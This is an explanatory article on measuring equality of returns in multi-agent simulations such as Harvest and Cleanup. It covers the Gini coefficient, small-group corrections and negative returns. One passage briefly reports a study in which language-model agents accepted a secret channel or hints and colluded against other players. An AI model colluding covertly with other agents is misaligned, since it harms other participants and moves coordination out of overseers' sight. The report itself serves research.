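# Measuring equality and inequality of returns in multi-agent simulations

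## What an equality metric is computed from

An equality metric measures how evenly agents in a simulation shared the rewards. Researchers compute it from a list of what each agent earned. The usual version is one minus the Gini coefficient, an index economists use to measure income inequality, so 1 means a perfectly even split and lower values mean less even ones. Researchers normally report it next to the group's total, because the total is the same whether four agents eat 25 apples each or one agent eats all 100.

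### From actions to returns

An agent is one decision-maker in the simulation. At each time step, every agent observes part of the world, picks an action (walk forward, turn, fire a beam) and receives a reward, which is a number the rules assign to what just happened. Eating an apple typically earns a reward of 1, and crossing empty ground earns 0. An episode is one run of the simulation from its starting state to its end, often 1,000 steps. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. The total return is the sum of all agents' returns, also called collective return, efficiency or the utilitarian metric.

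Most of the agents discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent begins by acting more or less at random, and over thousands of episodes a learning rule makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. When several agents learn at once, each one's surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too, and a little early luck can change what the whole group learns. Researchers therefore repeat the entire training run with fresh random numbers and call each repetition a seed. For instance, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) used ten seeds for each learning method in one of its games.

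Layout also matters. A map fixes where the walls, entrances, resources and starting positions are, and a game may have several maps. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games, includes one apple-gathering map with walls only around the edge and another with rooms that an agent can defend against the others.

How returns are shared is an interesting question only in some games. If all agents receive one common reward, their returns are identical by construction. If one agent's gain is always another's loss, no behaviour can make the group as a whole better off. Between these cases are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of autonomous vehicles that share road space with other vehicles and human drivers.

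The smallest standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Wu's payoffs, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Total return can be misleading even in this game, because it ranks one player exploiting the other, which produces 3 points in total, above mutual defection, which produces only 2 but divides them equally.

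### Harvest and Cleanup

Two mixed-motive games recur throughout this literature. The first is Harvest, which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced under the name "the commons game". Agents, twelve of them in several of the experiments, walk about a grid of squares and eat apples. An eaten apple can grow back on its square, and the chance that it does so at any step depends on how many uneaten apples remain within a distance of two squares:

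| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | never, until the episode ends |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent alone on the map benefits from leaving some apples uneaten. In a group, another agent will probably eat the apples that one agent leaves, so an agent that holds back gives up apples and may not save any. Once the agents have eaten every apple in a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the episode.

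Agents in Harvest can also fire a time-out beam, which removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either side's reward, but the target can't eat during those steps, and the shooter has spent some time chasing and aiming.

Later papers often use a different version of Harvest under the same name. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the time-out with a fine that deducts 1 from the shooter and 50 from the target, and slowed regrowth to at most 5% per step. The fine matters for measuring equality because an agent's return can now fall below zero.

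The second game, Cleanup, also comes from Hughes and colleagues. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as a river elsewhere on the map fills with waste. Waste enters the river at random, on about every second step, until it covers 40% of the water. At that saturation point, no apples grow. Each episode starts with the river saturated, so nobody gets any reward until somebody cleans it. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river is away from the orchard, where the others can eat the apples that its work has produced.

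Ordinary learners tend to leave the work to one agent. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Cleanup, rewarding each only for its own apples, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. All ten runs ended with one cleaner and one free rider.

### Four measures in place of one

A single learner's return adequately summarizes how well it is doing. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can do this for a group with mixed motives, and they proposed four metrics.

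*Efficiency* is the total return divided by the number of steps in the episode. If twelve agents gather 1,500 apples in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 1.5. The scaling varies between papers. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports the total without dividing by steps, which would be 1,500 in this example.

*Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns.

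*Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect rewards, calculated first for each agent and then averaged across agents. A group that eats everything at an even pace over the first 200 steps scores about 100, and one that eats at an even pace through all 1,000 steps scores about 500. Because each agent's average has equal weight, an agent that eats a single apple late in the episode counts as much as one that eats a hundred. The score can be high even when agents have eaten very little, because it measures only timing.

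*Peace* is the average number of agents not in time-out. With twelve agents, it is 12 if no beam ever hits. Each hit puts an agent in time-out for 25 steps, so 240 separate hits in a 1,000-step episode lower it to 6. The measure depends on the time-out rule, and Hughes and colleagues, whose beam fines agents, did not use it. For Cleanup, they counted the waste the agents cleared.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) gives a good argument for reporting several measures. In Cleanup, the total return first rises and then falls as more agents clean. A low total can therefore mean that too few agents clean and the apples fail to grow, or that too many clean and the penalty for cleaning (1 per shot in Gallego's version) outweighs the reward from the extra apples. Other measures can distinguish these cases. Sustainability is low when too few agents clean, and equality is low when too many do,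 because the cleaners lose reward while the harvesters collect it.

Gallego tested whether that information helps. A language model wrote a program to control ten agents, then revised it three times, each time after receiving the results. In one condition it received only the average return, and in the other it also received all four measures. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, efficiency in Cleanup was 1.79 in the first condition and 2.75 in the second. The ranges overlap widely (1.16 to 2.57 and 1.44 to 3.49), so the size of the gain is uncertain. In Gathering, a simpler apple game in which a low total does not have two opposite causes, efficiency was nearly equal in the two conditions (4.58 and 4.59), as the explanation predicts.

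The equality score is also inadequate on its own. When Wei and colleagues trained two selfish agents on Harvest, the pair scored 0.99 on equality, the highest of the four methods compared, but they depleted the apples and collected about a third less than agents trained with the best method. The comparison used only one seed, but the result is unsurprising, since two agents can deplete the apples together and still collect equal shares.

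### Naivety, tragedy, maturity

Perolat and colleagues provided the standard illustration of how returns can mislead when they trained a group of agents on an open Harvest map. A single agent, training alone on a small map, had improved steadily until it harvested sustainably and nearly optimally. The group instead went through three phases.

The first, naivety, lasted for about 900 episodes. The agents moved at random and ate whatever they bumped into. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, and the total return was close to the highest it ever reached. The agents detected no benefit from firing the beam, so they soon stopped and peace rose.

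In the tragedy phase that followed, the agents had learned to head for the densest patches and strip them, and about 500 steps into an episode nothing was left to eat or to regrow. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when acting randomly. The harvest fell because every agent had become better at harvesting than it was at the start.

Maturity began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples are scarce, knocking out a rival leaves more for the shooter. They then began firing when apples were less scarce, and later when apples were abundant, so peace fell steadily. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, because agents in time-out can't eat and constant firing kept the number of active harvesters low enough for the apples to recover. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, final sustainability was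 considerably lower, which supports this explanation.

Returns started high, fell and then recovered, so someone following only the returns could have missed that the agents behaved differently at the end than at the start. In the early episodes, all the agents were in play and none were fighting. By the late episodes, according to Wu's retelling of the result, the apples survived because agents excluded their competitors, not because they voluntarily held back.

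Peace reflects that change, but it measures only how many agents are in time-out at a given moment, not which ones. At the same level of peace, the returns may end up nearly equal if the time-outs fall on everybody in turn, but will be far apart if the same few agents spend every episode in time-out. Perolat and colleagues found that inequality rose on maps whose walls made exclusion easier, but they needed a measure of how the returns were spread to see it.

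### An index borrowed from the study of incomes

They took that measure from a 1912 book by the Italian statistician Corrado Gini. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, find 13 formulations of the index in that book, but Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, describes a more gradual development. In 1912 Gini proposed the mean difference, which measures how far apart the values in a list are. In 1914 he introduced a "concentration ratio" for questions such as the distribution of wealth, and in 1915 Gaetano Pietra derived the exact formula in common use today. In both accounts, the index developed around incomes and wealth. It carries over easily to simulations because a return is one number per agent, just as an income is one number per person.

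The 2017 equality metric is still used, increasingly in studies where the agents are language models. Gallego gives the same formula. So does Borah (2026) in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, where four language-model agents draw on a shared pool of money and one may have more power than the rest. Borah took the metric from GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents manage a common resource month by month. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the GovSim version but lists it under the heading "Inequality", although a score of 1 means that all agents gained the same amount. It is therefore useful to check whether a higher score in a paper means more equality or less.

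These newer studies look at individual returns for the same reason as the older ones, which is that a total doesn't show how rewards are distributed. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered pairs of agents a private channel or secret hints in a text version of Cleanup. The pairs that accepted the offer coordinated against the other players, and the rewards became less equal. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on variants of Harvest and Cleanup with hidden rules. Every team eventually exhausted the Harvest apples. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the work, and in a mixed team one cooperative agent was able to keep the apples growing but reduced its own return by doing so. The team's average return would include those apples but wouldn't show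 that agent's loss.

Suppose, then, that an episode ends and four agents have the returns

(10, 20, 30, 40).

The total is 100 and the mean is 25. The same total could have come from (25, 25, 25, 25) or from (0, 0, 0, 100), and the list lies somewhere between those two. The top agent earned four times as much as the bottom one, and the top half of the group holds 70% of the reward. Making the rewards equal would require moving 20 of the 100 points from agents above the mean to agents below it. Each of these three measurements uses only part of the information in the list. For example, the ratio of top to bottom would be the same if the two middle agents had earned 11 and 39. The Gini coefficient uses the gap between every pair of agents.

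## The Gini coefficient and the Equality metric, step by step

### All the gaps between agents

The list (10, 20, 30, 40) contains six pairs of agents. The gaps between their returns are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100. Perolat and colleagues turn gaps like these into an equality score with the formula

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), and E = 1 − G.

N is the number of agents, Rᵢ is the return of agent i, and the vertical bars mean that a gap counts as positive whichever agent is ahead. The double sum runs over every ordered pair, so it counts each gap twice. It also compares each agent with itself, which adds zero. In the example, the top of the fraction is 200 and the bottom is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so G = 0.25 and E = 0.75.

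Dividing the 200 by the 16 comparisons gives an average gap of 12.5, which is half the mean return of 25. G is half of that ratio, or 0.25. The halving keeps G below 1, because the average gap can come close to twice the mean when one agent earns nearly everything.

G also depends on the middle values in the list. If 11 and 39 replaced 20 and 30, the six gaps would add up to 118 and G would be 0.295.

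### The same number from ranks

Sorting the returns from lowest to highest gives a shortcut. The agent in position i earned more than i − 1 of the others and less than N − i of them. In the sum of gaps, its return therefore appears i − 1 times with a plus sign and N − i times with a minus sign, a net weight of 2i − N − 1. Writing R₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest return,

G = Σᵢ (2i − N − 1) R₍ᵢ₎ / (N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

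With four agents, the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The weighted sum in the example is −30 − 20 + 30 + 120 = 100. Dividing it by 4 × 100 gives 0.25 again.

Davidson (2008), in *Reliable Inference for the Gini Index*, uses an equivalent version that starts by weighting each income by the fraction of people at or below it. He points out that the result depends on whether that fraction includes the person whose income is being weighted. In the four-agent example, including them gives G = 0.5 and excluding them gives 0. Davidson counts each person as half, which gives 0.25 and also guarantees that a list of identical incomes scores exactly zero. The choice has a large effect here because there are only four agents, but it would hardly matter in a survey of a million households.

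### The same number from the Lorenz curve

The Lorenz curve shows how much of the total the poorest agents hold. For the example:

| Poorest fraction of agents | Share of total return |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% |

Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives a curve. If all agents had earned the same, the curve would be the diagonal, because the poorest 25% would hold 25% of the returns, and so on. Any inequality makes the curve fall below the diagonal. The classical definition of the Gini coefficient, which Davidson also gives, is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

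The area under the Lorenz curve consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide, with areas of 0.0125, 0.05, 0.1125 and 0.2, which add up to 0.375. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the area between them is 0.125, and doubling it gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The equality metric is one minus the Gini coefficient, or 0.75, which is twice the area under the Lorenz curve.

This must agree with the rank formula. The poorest agent's share raises the curve at every later point, while the richest agent's share raises it only at the end. Adding up the strips therefore gives weights in E that fall from the poorest agent's return to the richest agent's, in the same equal steps as in the rank formula.

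The curve holds more information than the area does. Dniestrzański (2015), in *Gini Index and Angle Measure as Special Cases of a Wider Family*, notes that when k of N agents earn nothing and the rest share equally, G is k/N. So a group in which one agent gets nothing and three get 33.3 each has G = 0.25, the same as (10, 20, 30, 40). A reader can't tell from an E of 0.75 whether the returns rise in even steps or one agent gets nothing while the others share equally. Other indices do distinguish these two cases.

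Dniestrzański calls the index a kind of "poverty counter" because G is never smaller than the fraction of agents with a return of zero. If three of twelve Harvest agents eat nothing, E can't exceed 0.75, however evenly the other nine divide the apples.

### What changes the score and what doesn't

Economists judge an inequality index by how it responds to specified changes in the list. The Gini coefficient passes all but one of the usual tests, and that one matters a good deal in simulations.

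Rearranging the list doesn't change G. For example, (40, 10, 30, 20) has the same six gaps, so G is still 0.25. This property is called anonymity, and it means that E doesn't show which agents got the higher returns.

Multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change the Gini coefficient either. Doubling (10, 20, 30, 40) to (20, 40, 60, 80) doubles both the gaps between returns and their total, so the ratio of the two stays the same. The coefficient is therefore the same whether an apple is worth 1 point or 10. It is also the same whether a group gathers 10 apples or 1,000, as long as the members' shares are in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4 in both cases.

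Adding the same amount to every return changes the score, because the gaps between returns stay the same while the total changes. In *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, Vila and Saulo (2025) give the new coefficient as G × μ/(μ + a), where μ is the original mean and a is the amount added. Adding 25 to each agent's return in the example produces (35, 45, 55, 65), with G = 0.125 and E = 0.875. Subtracting 5 from each original return instead produces (5, 15, 25, 35), with G = 0.3125 and E of about 0.69.

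This seems reasonable for incomes, since a gap of 10 matters less to people who have 1,000 than to people who have 20, but it's more awkward in a simulation. Suppose a designer gives every agent an extra 0.025 points per step, and each episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps. Every return rises by 25 whatever the agents do, so the bonus gives them no reason to act differently, yet E goes from 0.75 to 0.875. Two versions of a game that differ only in a survival bonus or a penalty per step can therefore produce different equality scores from identical behaviour. A large enough penalty pushes some returns below zero, where the formula stops working properly.

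The transfer principle requires that moving reward from a richer agent to a poorer one, without reversing their order, never raises measured inequality. Moving 5 points from the top agent to the bottom one gives (15, 20, 30, 35), and G falls from 0.25 to 0.175. The condition about order is necessary because moving 30 points would only swap the two agents' rewards.

The Gini coefficient satisfies the principle in a strong form, since every such transfer lowers it. By the rank formula, a transfer of d points between positions i and j lowers G by 2(j − i)d divided by N times the total return. For a given d, only the number of places between the two agents matters. Moving 5 points from the agent with 30 to the agent with 20 lowers G by 0.025, a third as much as the transfer from top to bottom. Moving 5 points from 20 to 10, or from 40 to 30, has the same effect. The Gini coefficient therefore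 doesn't reflect the view that helping the worst-off agent should count for more than a transfer among the richest.

Finally, copying the whole group leaves G unchanged. Two agents at each level, (10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40), give the same Lorenz curve as one. Economists call this replication invariance, and it lets them compare a small country with a large one.

Adding the same agent to two groups with equal G can make their G values differ. Dniestrzański gives the lists (1, 4, 5) and (2, 2, 6), both with a G of 0.267. When an agent with a return of 2 joins each group, G becomes 0.292 and 0.25, respectively. A researcher who drops a malfunctioning agent before computing E may therefore change both scores and which of two conditions looks more equal.

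### Why E doesn't reach zero

When one agent takes everything, as in the list (0, 0, 0, 100), three pairs have a gap of 100 and the other three have no gap. The double sum is 600, so G is 600/800 = 0.75 and E is 0.25.

No list of four non-negative returns has a lower E. The gap between two non-negative returns is never larger than their sum. If we replace every gap between two different agents with that sum, each return appears 2(N − 1) times in the numerator, so the original numerator can't exceed 2(N − 1) times the total return. Dividing by 2N times the total return shows that G is at most (N − 1)/N, so E is at least 1/N. This minimum is 0.5 for two agents and 0.083 for the twelve agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiments.

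With the formula above, when one agent has everything, G approaches 1 and E approaches 0 only as the number of agents grows. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), a paper on the difficulty of computing equilibria in games, states this limit for one person holding all the wealth in a growing population. People often read G = 1, or E = 0, as meaning that one agent has everything, without reference to this limit. For example, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which weights the total reward by equality, gives the range of G as 0 to 1 without mentioning the number of agents.

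Researchers who work with pairs of agents tend to give the correct maximum for G, perhaps because for two agents it is 0.5, far below 1. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents trade coloured chips to cross a board. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't scores 0. For two players, G is the gap between their scores divided by twice the total, and Wyse and colleagues state that 0.5 is complete inequality. If one player finishes with 90 points and the other with 50, G is 40/280, or 0.14. If only one finishes, G is 0.5 whatever that player's score. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) gives the same maximum for the division of work between two foraging robots.

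The mistake is less visible in larger groups, but it can still affect results. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked language models to distribute tasks among twelve recipients. They measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and multiplied it by efficiency, the return on what the tasks cost. They say a Gini of 1 means that one participant receives everything, but the maximum their formula can give for twelve recipients is 11/12. An allocator that gives every task to one recipient would therefore keep a twelfth of its efficiency score, even though they say they multiplied the two measures to punish that kind of imbalance heavily.

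This matters at the top of the benchmark's table, where a simple rule that favours the recipients with the highest returns scored 31.24, ahead of the best language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, at 30.13. If the published scores are averages over the benchmark's cases, rescaling fairness so that a monopoly scores zero would lower the rule's score to about 23 and the model's to about 28, reversing their order.

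### The correction for small groups

That rescaling multiplies G by N/(N − 1), which is equivalent to leaving out each agent's comparison with itself. In the example, the double sum of 200 then covers 12 comparisons instead of 16, so the average gap is 16.7. Dividing this by twice the mean gives a corrected Gini of 0.333 and an E of 0.667. When one agent has everything, the corrected Gini is 1 and E is 0, whatever the size of the group.

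The table shows the floor that the correction removes, and what happens to an uncorrected score of 0.75.

| Number of agents | Lowest uncorrected E | E = 0.75 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.747 |

Papers use both versions under the same name. Borah uses the uncorrected one, so if one of the four agents in that study took the entire pool, equality would still be 0.25. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2020) uses the corrected one. In its simulation, four agents gather materials, trade and build houses, and a learned tax policy redistributes the coins they earn. The agents differ in skill, earning 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. If each built the same number of houses and had no other income, equality would be 0.81 with the correction and 0.86 without it.

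Wei and colleagues also divide by N − 1, so their statement that E = 0 means one agent monopolizes the rewards is correct. Their two selfish agents in Cleanup, one cleaning while the other ate, scored 0.34. Two agents with non-negative returns could not score that low under the 2017 formula, which lacks this correction and gives 0.67 for the same runs. Wei and colleagues' own method scored 0.77, or about 0.89 uncorrected. With two agents the correction doubles every difference between scores, so the improvement of 0.43 would be about 0.22 without it.

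The uncorrected and corrected Gini coefficients are easy to confuse. Dniestrzański reports the uncorrected value, 0.25, for (1, 2, 3, 4), but the corrected value, 0.556, for (0, 1, 2, 3). The uncorrected value for the second list is 0.417.

If every group has the same number of agents, the choice of version can't change which group scores as more equal, because the correction stretches all the scores by the same factor. The choice does matter when someone interprets a single score, compares groups of different sizes, or multiplies equality by another quantity, as in Shi and colleagues' leaderboard.

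The correction removes replication invariance. Duplicating every agent in (10, 20, 30, 40) lowers the corrected Gini from 0.333 to 0.286, and duplicating all eight agents lowers it to 0.267, although the richest quarter of the agents still holds 40% of the reward.

No correction can avoid this, because no index can give every monopoly a score of 1, keep the same score when every agent is duplicated, and always rise when a gap widens. An index that met the first two requirements would give (0, 100) a score of 1, and its duplicated version, (0, 0, 100, 100), would also score 1. If one of the two rich agents then gave everything to the other, the list would become (0, 0, 0, 200). This widens the gap, so the third requirement means the score must rise above 1. But the new list is a monopoly, so the first requirement means it must score exactly 1.

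### A whole group or a sample from a larger one

Economists developed the correction for a different purpose. They usually estimate a population's inequality from a sample of people, and the uncorrected Gini of a small sample tends to be too low.

The self-comparisons also cause this error. If we draw N people independently from a large population, the gap between any two of them is, on average, equal to the average gap in the population. But N of the N² comparisons pair a person with themselves, and these zeros pull the average down. Davidson calculates that the error is roughly −G/N and that multiplying by N/(N − 1) removes most of it. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) traces this factor to work by Jasso in 1979, before Davidson's paper.

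An exponential distribution of returns, in which many agents earn a little and a few earn a lot, has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The uncorrected Gini averages 0.25 in samples of two agents, 0.375 in samples of four and 0.458 in samples of twelve. E therefore averages 0.75 for groups of two and 0.542 for groups of twelve, so smaller groups look more equal even though all the returns come from the same distribution.

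Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, found this downward bias for three common income distributions and argued that it is far more general. His main concern was industries with few firms, where he says the bias has often misled researchers about trends in concentration. In his example, after adjusting the Gini and controlling for market conditions, he finds the same spread of relative firm sizes in larger shipping cartels as in smaller ones. Comparing the Gini coefficients of a four-agent simulation and a twelve-agent one raises much the same problem.

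The adjustment doesn't remove all the bias in general, and Deltas found that the remaining bias can go in either direction. Vila and Saulo show that the corrected Gini is right on average for the gamma family of distributions, which includes the exponential, but not for Poisson or geometric distributions. Those two describe whole-number counts, and a tally of apples is also a whole-number count. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) simulates a population of two types with different distributions, and the corrected Gini was too high in samples of 10 to 16. Cleanup groups often contain two types, cleaners and harvesters, so they may be closer to this case than to the single-distribution ones.

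Whether to use the corrected G depends on whether the list covers the whole population or only a sample. If twelve agents play an episode and the question is how those twelve shared the reward, the list is the whole population, so there is no sampling bias to remove and the uncorrected G is exact. If a researcher trains a hundred agents, puts four of them into each episode and wants to know about inequality among the hundred, the four are a sample and the correction helps.

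Even then, the statistical argument applies only loosely, because it assumes independent draws and agents in one episode are not independent. When one agent eats an apple, the others can't eat it. Putting twelve agents on a map instead of four also changes how much competition each one faces, so the returns of four agents are not simply a smaller sample of the returns of twelve.

A second reason to use the correction, unrelated to sampling, is to make zero mean monopoly at every group size. This seems the better choice in a two-agent game, since few readers will guess that the worst possible uncorrected score is 0.5. For comparisons between group sizes, the two versions measure different things. In both (0, 100) and (0, 0, 100, 100), half the agents hold everything, and the uncorrected E is 0.5. The corrected E is 0 for the pair, which is as unequal as a pair can be, and 0.333 for the group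 of four, which could still become more unequal.

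## Negative and near-zero returns

E can't fall below 1/N if no agent's return is negative. Many simulations break that condition because their rules take points away as well as give them. Some let agents punish each other, as with the fines in Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest. Others deduct points for an action, such as cleaning in Gallego's Cleanup, or for a mistake. In the bluffing card game that Zeng and Rudzicz ran alongside Cleanup, a player loses a point for wrongly accusing an honest player.

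### When the fines exceed the apples

Suppose four agents in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest eat 41, 51, 61 and 71 apples. The total is 224 and E is 0.89. Now suppose that each of them also fires one shot that hits somebody, at a cost of 1 point, and takes one hit, at a cost of 50. Everyone loses 51 points, and the returns become

(−10, 0, 10, 20).

The six gaps still add up to 100, so the double sum is still 200. But the total is now 20, which makes G = 200/(2 × 4 × 20) = 1.25 and E = −0.25. The list (10, 20, 30, 40) has the same gaps but an E of 0.75, because its total of 100 makes the denominator five times larger.

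Lowering all four returns together shows how the formula behaves as the total falls:

| Returns | Total | G | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20, 30, 40) | 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 10, 20, 30) | 60 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| (−10, 0, 10, 20) | 20 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| (−14, −4, 6, 16) | 4 | 6.25 | −5.25 |
| (−15, −5, 5, 15) | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| (−16, −6, 4, 14) | −4 | −6.25 | 7.25 |
| (−40, −30, −20, −10) | −100 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

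When the total return is close to zero, a single apple can change E substantially. If the top agent in (−14, −4, 6, 16) eats one fewer apple, the returns become slightly more equal, yet E drops from −5.25 to −7.08.

When the total return is negative, E is above 1, the score for perfect equality, unless all returns are equal. The ranking also reverses, so among groups with the same total, less equal ones score higher. For example, a group of four agents that each lose 25 points scores 1, while a group with returns of (−40, −30, −20, −10) has the same total but scores 1.25.

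Dividing by the absolute value of the mean keeps G from turning negative. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) scales the gaps this way and defines the index for any distribution whose mean isn't zero. The last list in the table then has a G of 0.25, the same as its positive counterpart (10, 20, 30, 40), which makes sense if G is meant to measure how evenly the agents shared a loss. G still grows without limit as the mean approaches zero.

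### Four repairs to the same list

*Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) describes the problem with negative values as easy to fix by adjusting the definition. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019) reviewed the usual fixes in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* and found faults in all of them. They divide by N − 1 throughout, but the calculations below use the uncorrected divisor N so that the results are comparable with the 1.25 above.

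S is the double sum of gaps, T⁺ is the sum of the positive returns, and T⁻ is the size of the losses. In the example, S = 200, T⁺ = 30 and T⁻ = 10.

The simplest repair is to set negative returns to zero, which the OECD recommends for household incomes. The list becomes (0, 0, 10, 20), and the ordinary formula gives 140/(2 × 4 × 30) = 0.583. Every agent stays in the list and G stays in its usual range, but the size of a loss no longer matters, so an agent that lost 1,000 points would count the same as one that lost 10. De Battisti and colleagues show that the result equals the Gini coefficient the group would have if the agents with positive returns had covered all the losses, each in proportion to its return, although no such compensation took place. The returns would then be (0, 0, 6.67, 13.33), which also gives 0.583.

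Researchers can also drop the agents with negative returns. That leaves (0, 10, 20), and with N = 3 the formula gives 80/(2 × 3 × 30) = 0.444. This may do little harm in a survey of thousands of households, but in a simulation the missing agent may be the one that cleaned the river for everybody else or took all the fines, and its low return is a large part of what an equality metric should detect. Dropping negative returns never gives a higher G than setting them to zero, which never gives a higher G than the plain formula.

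Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed a correction in 1982 that keeps all the gaps and enlarges the denominator. In the example, the Lorenz curve dips below the horizontal axis because the poorest quarter of the agents holds −50% of the total, the poorest half also holds −50%, and the poorest three quarters hold 0%. The area between the curve and the diagonal is 0.625, larger than the whole triangle under the diagonal (0.5), which is why G can exceed 1. The correction adds the area below the axis, 0.25, to the denominator, which gives 0.625/0.75 = 0.833.

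The same correction in terms of gaps is

S / (S₀ + 2N(T⁺ − T⁻)),

where S₀ is the double sum of gaps among the poorest agents whose returns cancel out to zero. Here −10, 0 and 10 cancel out, so S₀ is 80 and the result is 200/(80 + 160), again 0.833. Usually the returns don't cancel exactly at a whole agent. Berrebi and Silber (1985) supplied the formula for that case, in which the last agent counts only in part.

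The corrected index stays below 1 and equals the ordinary G when no return is negative, but it approaches 1 whenever losses almost cancel gains, however they are distributed. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, in *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, give examples with ten people and a total of 0.01. In one, nine people lose 5 each and the tenth gains 45.01. In another, one person loses 45, another gains 45.01 and the other eight have nothing. The index is within a hundred-millionth of 1 in both.

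Their own normalization divides by gains and losses added together:

S / (2N(T⁺ + T⁻)) = 200/(2 × 4 × 40) = 0.625.

T⁺ + T⁻ is the sum of the absolute values of the returns, so this is the ordinary formula with that sum in the denominator. Its maximum is (N − 1)/N, as for non-negative returns, and occurs when one agent has all the gains and another has all the losses. The published version uses N − 1 instead of N, so the maximum is 1 and the example scores 0.833, which matches the previous correction only by coincidence. On the ten-person lists, the published version gives 0.556 for the nine small losers and 1 for the single large one. It also works when the total is zero or negative, and is undefined only if every return is zero.

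Its weakness appears when one agent covers another's loss. If the agent with 10 points gives them all to the agent with −10, the list becomes (0, 0, 0, 20). By the transfer principle, measured inequality shouldn't rise.

| Method | (−10, 0, 10, 20) | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.583 | 0.75 |
| Negatives dropped | 0.444 | 0.75 |
| Chen–Tsaur–Rhai and Berrebi–Silber | 0.833 | 0.75 |
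| Raffinetti–Siletti–Vernizzi | 0.625 | 0.75 |

All the methods agree after the transfer because no negative returns remain. Only the plain formula and the Chen–Tsaur–Rhai correction fall. The Raffinetti–Siletti–Vernizzi index rises because eliminating the loss reduces the combined size of gains and losses from 40 to 20, which halves the denominator, while the double sum of gaps falls only from 200 to 120. De Battisti and colleagues prove that the Chen–Tsaur–Rhai index never rises when transfers from the agents with the smallest positive returns cancel the losses, as in this example.

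### Variability without concentration

De Battisti and colleagues conclude that when some values are negative, the Gini coefficient no longer measures concentration, the extent to which a few members hold the total. An agent's percentage of the total then no longer describes how the total is divided. In (−10, 0, 10, 20), the top agent has 100% of the total even though another agent has 10 points, and in (−14, −4, 6, 16), the top agent has 400% of the total.

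Among non-negative returns, inequality is greatest when one agent has everything. If agents can go into debt without limit, inequality also has no maximum, because moving another point from the poorest agent to the richest always increases it. A score therefore can't measure how close a group is to complete inequality, even when G looks normal. For example, the list (−5, 5, 15, 25) has a G of 0.625, but with negative returns G is not limited to the usual range of 0 to 1.

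G now measures only relative variability, the size of the average gap compared with the mean. A G of 1.25 still correctly reflects an average gap of 12.5, which is two and a half times the mean return of 5.

De Battisti and colleagues recommend keeping the plain G and reporting the normalized Raffinetti–Siletti–Vernizzi index beside it, as do Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi (2017). Reporting both is informative because G equals that index multiplied by (T⁺ + T⁻)/(T⁺ − T⁻), a ratio that grows as losses cancel more of the gains. In the four-agent example, the index is 0.625 and the ratio is 2, so G is 1.25.

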